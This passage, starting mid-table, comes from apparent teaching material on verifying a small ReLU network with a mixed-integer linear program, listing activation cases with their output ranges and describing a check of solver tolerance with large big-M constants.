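| Active | Inactive | $x_1 \geq x_2$, $x_2 \leq 0.5$ | $4x_2 + 3.25$ | [3.25, 5.25] |
| Active | Active | $x_1 \geq x_2$, $x_2 \geq 0.5$ | $6x_2 + 2.25$ | [5.25, 8.25] |

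The MILP must therefore give 3.25 and 8.25 for $x_{11}$. Repeating the test with −10,000 and 10,000 as the constants for both unstable neurons is useful. In exact arithmetic the results would stay the same, so any change comes from the solver's tolerances and rounding.
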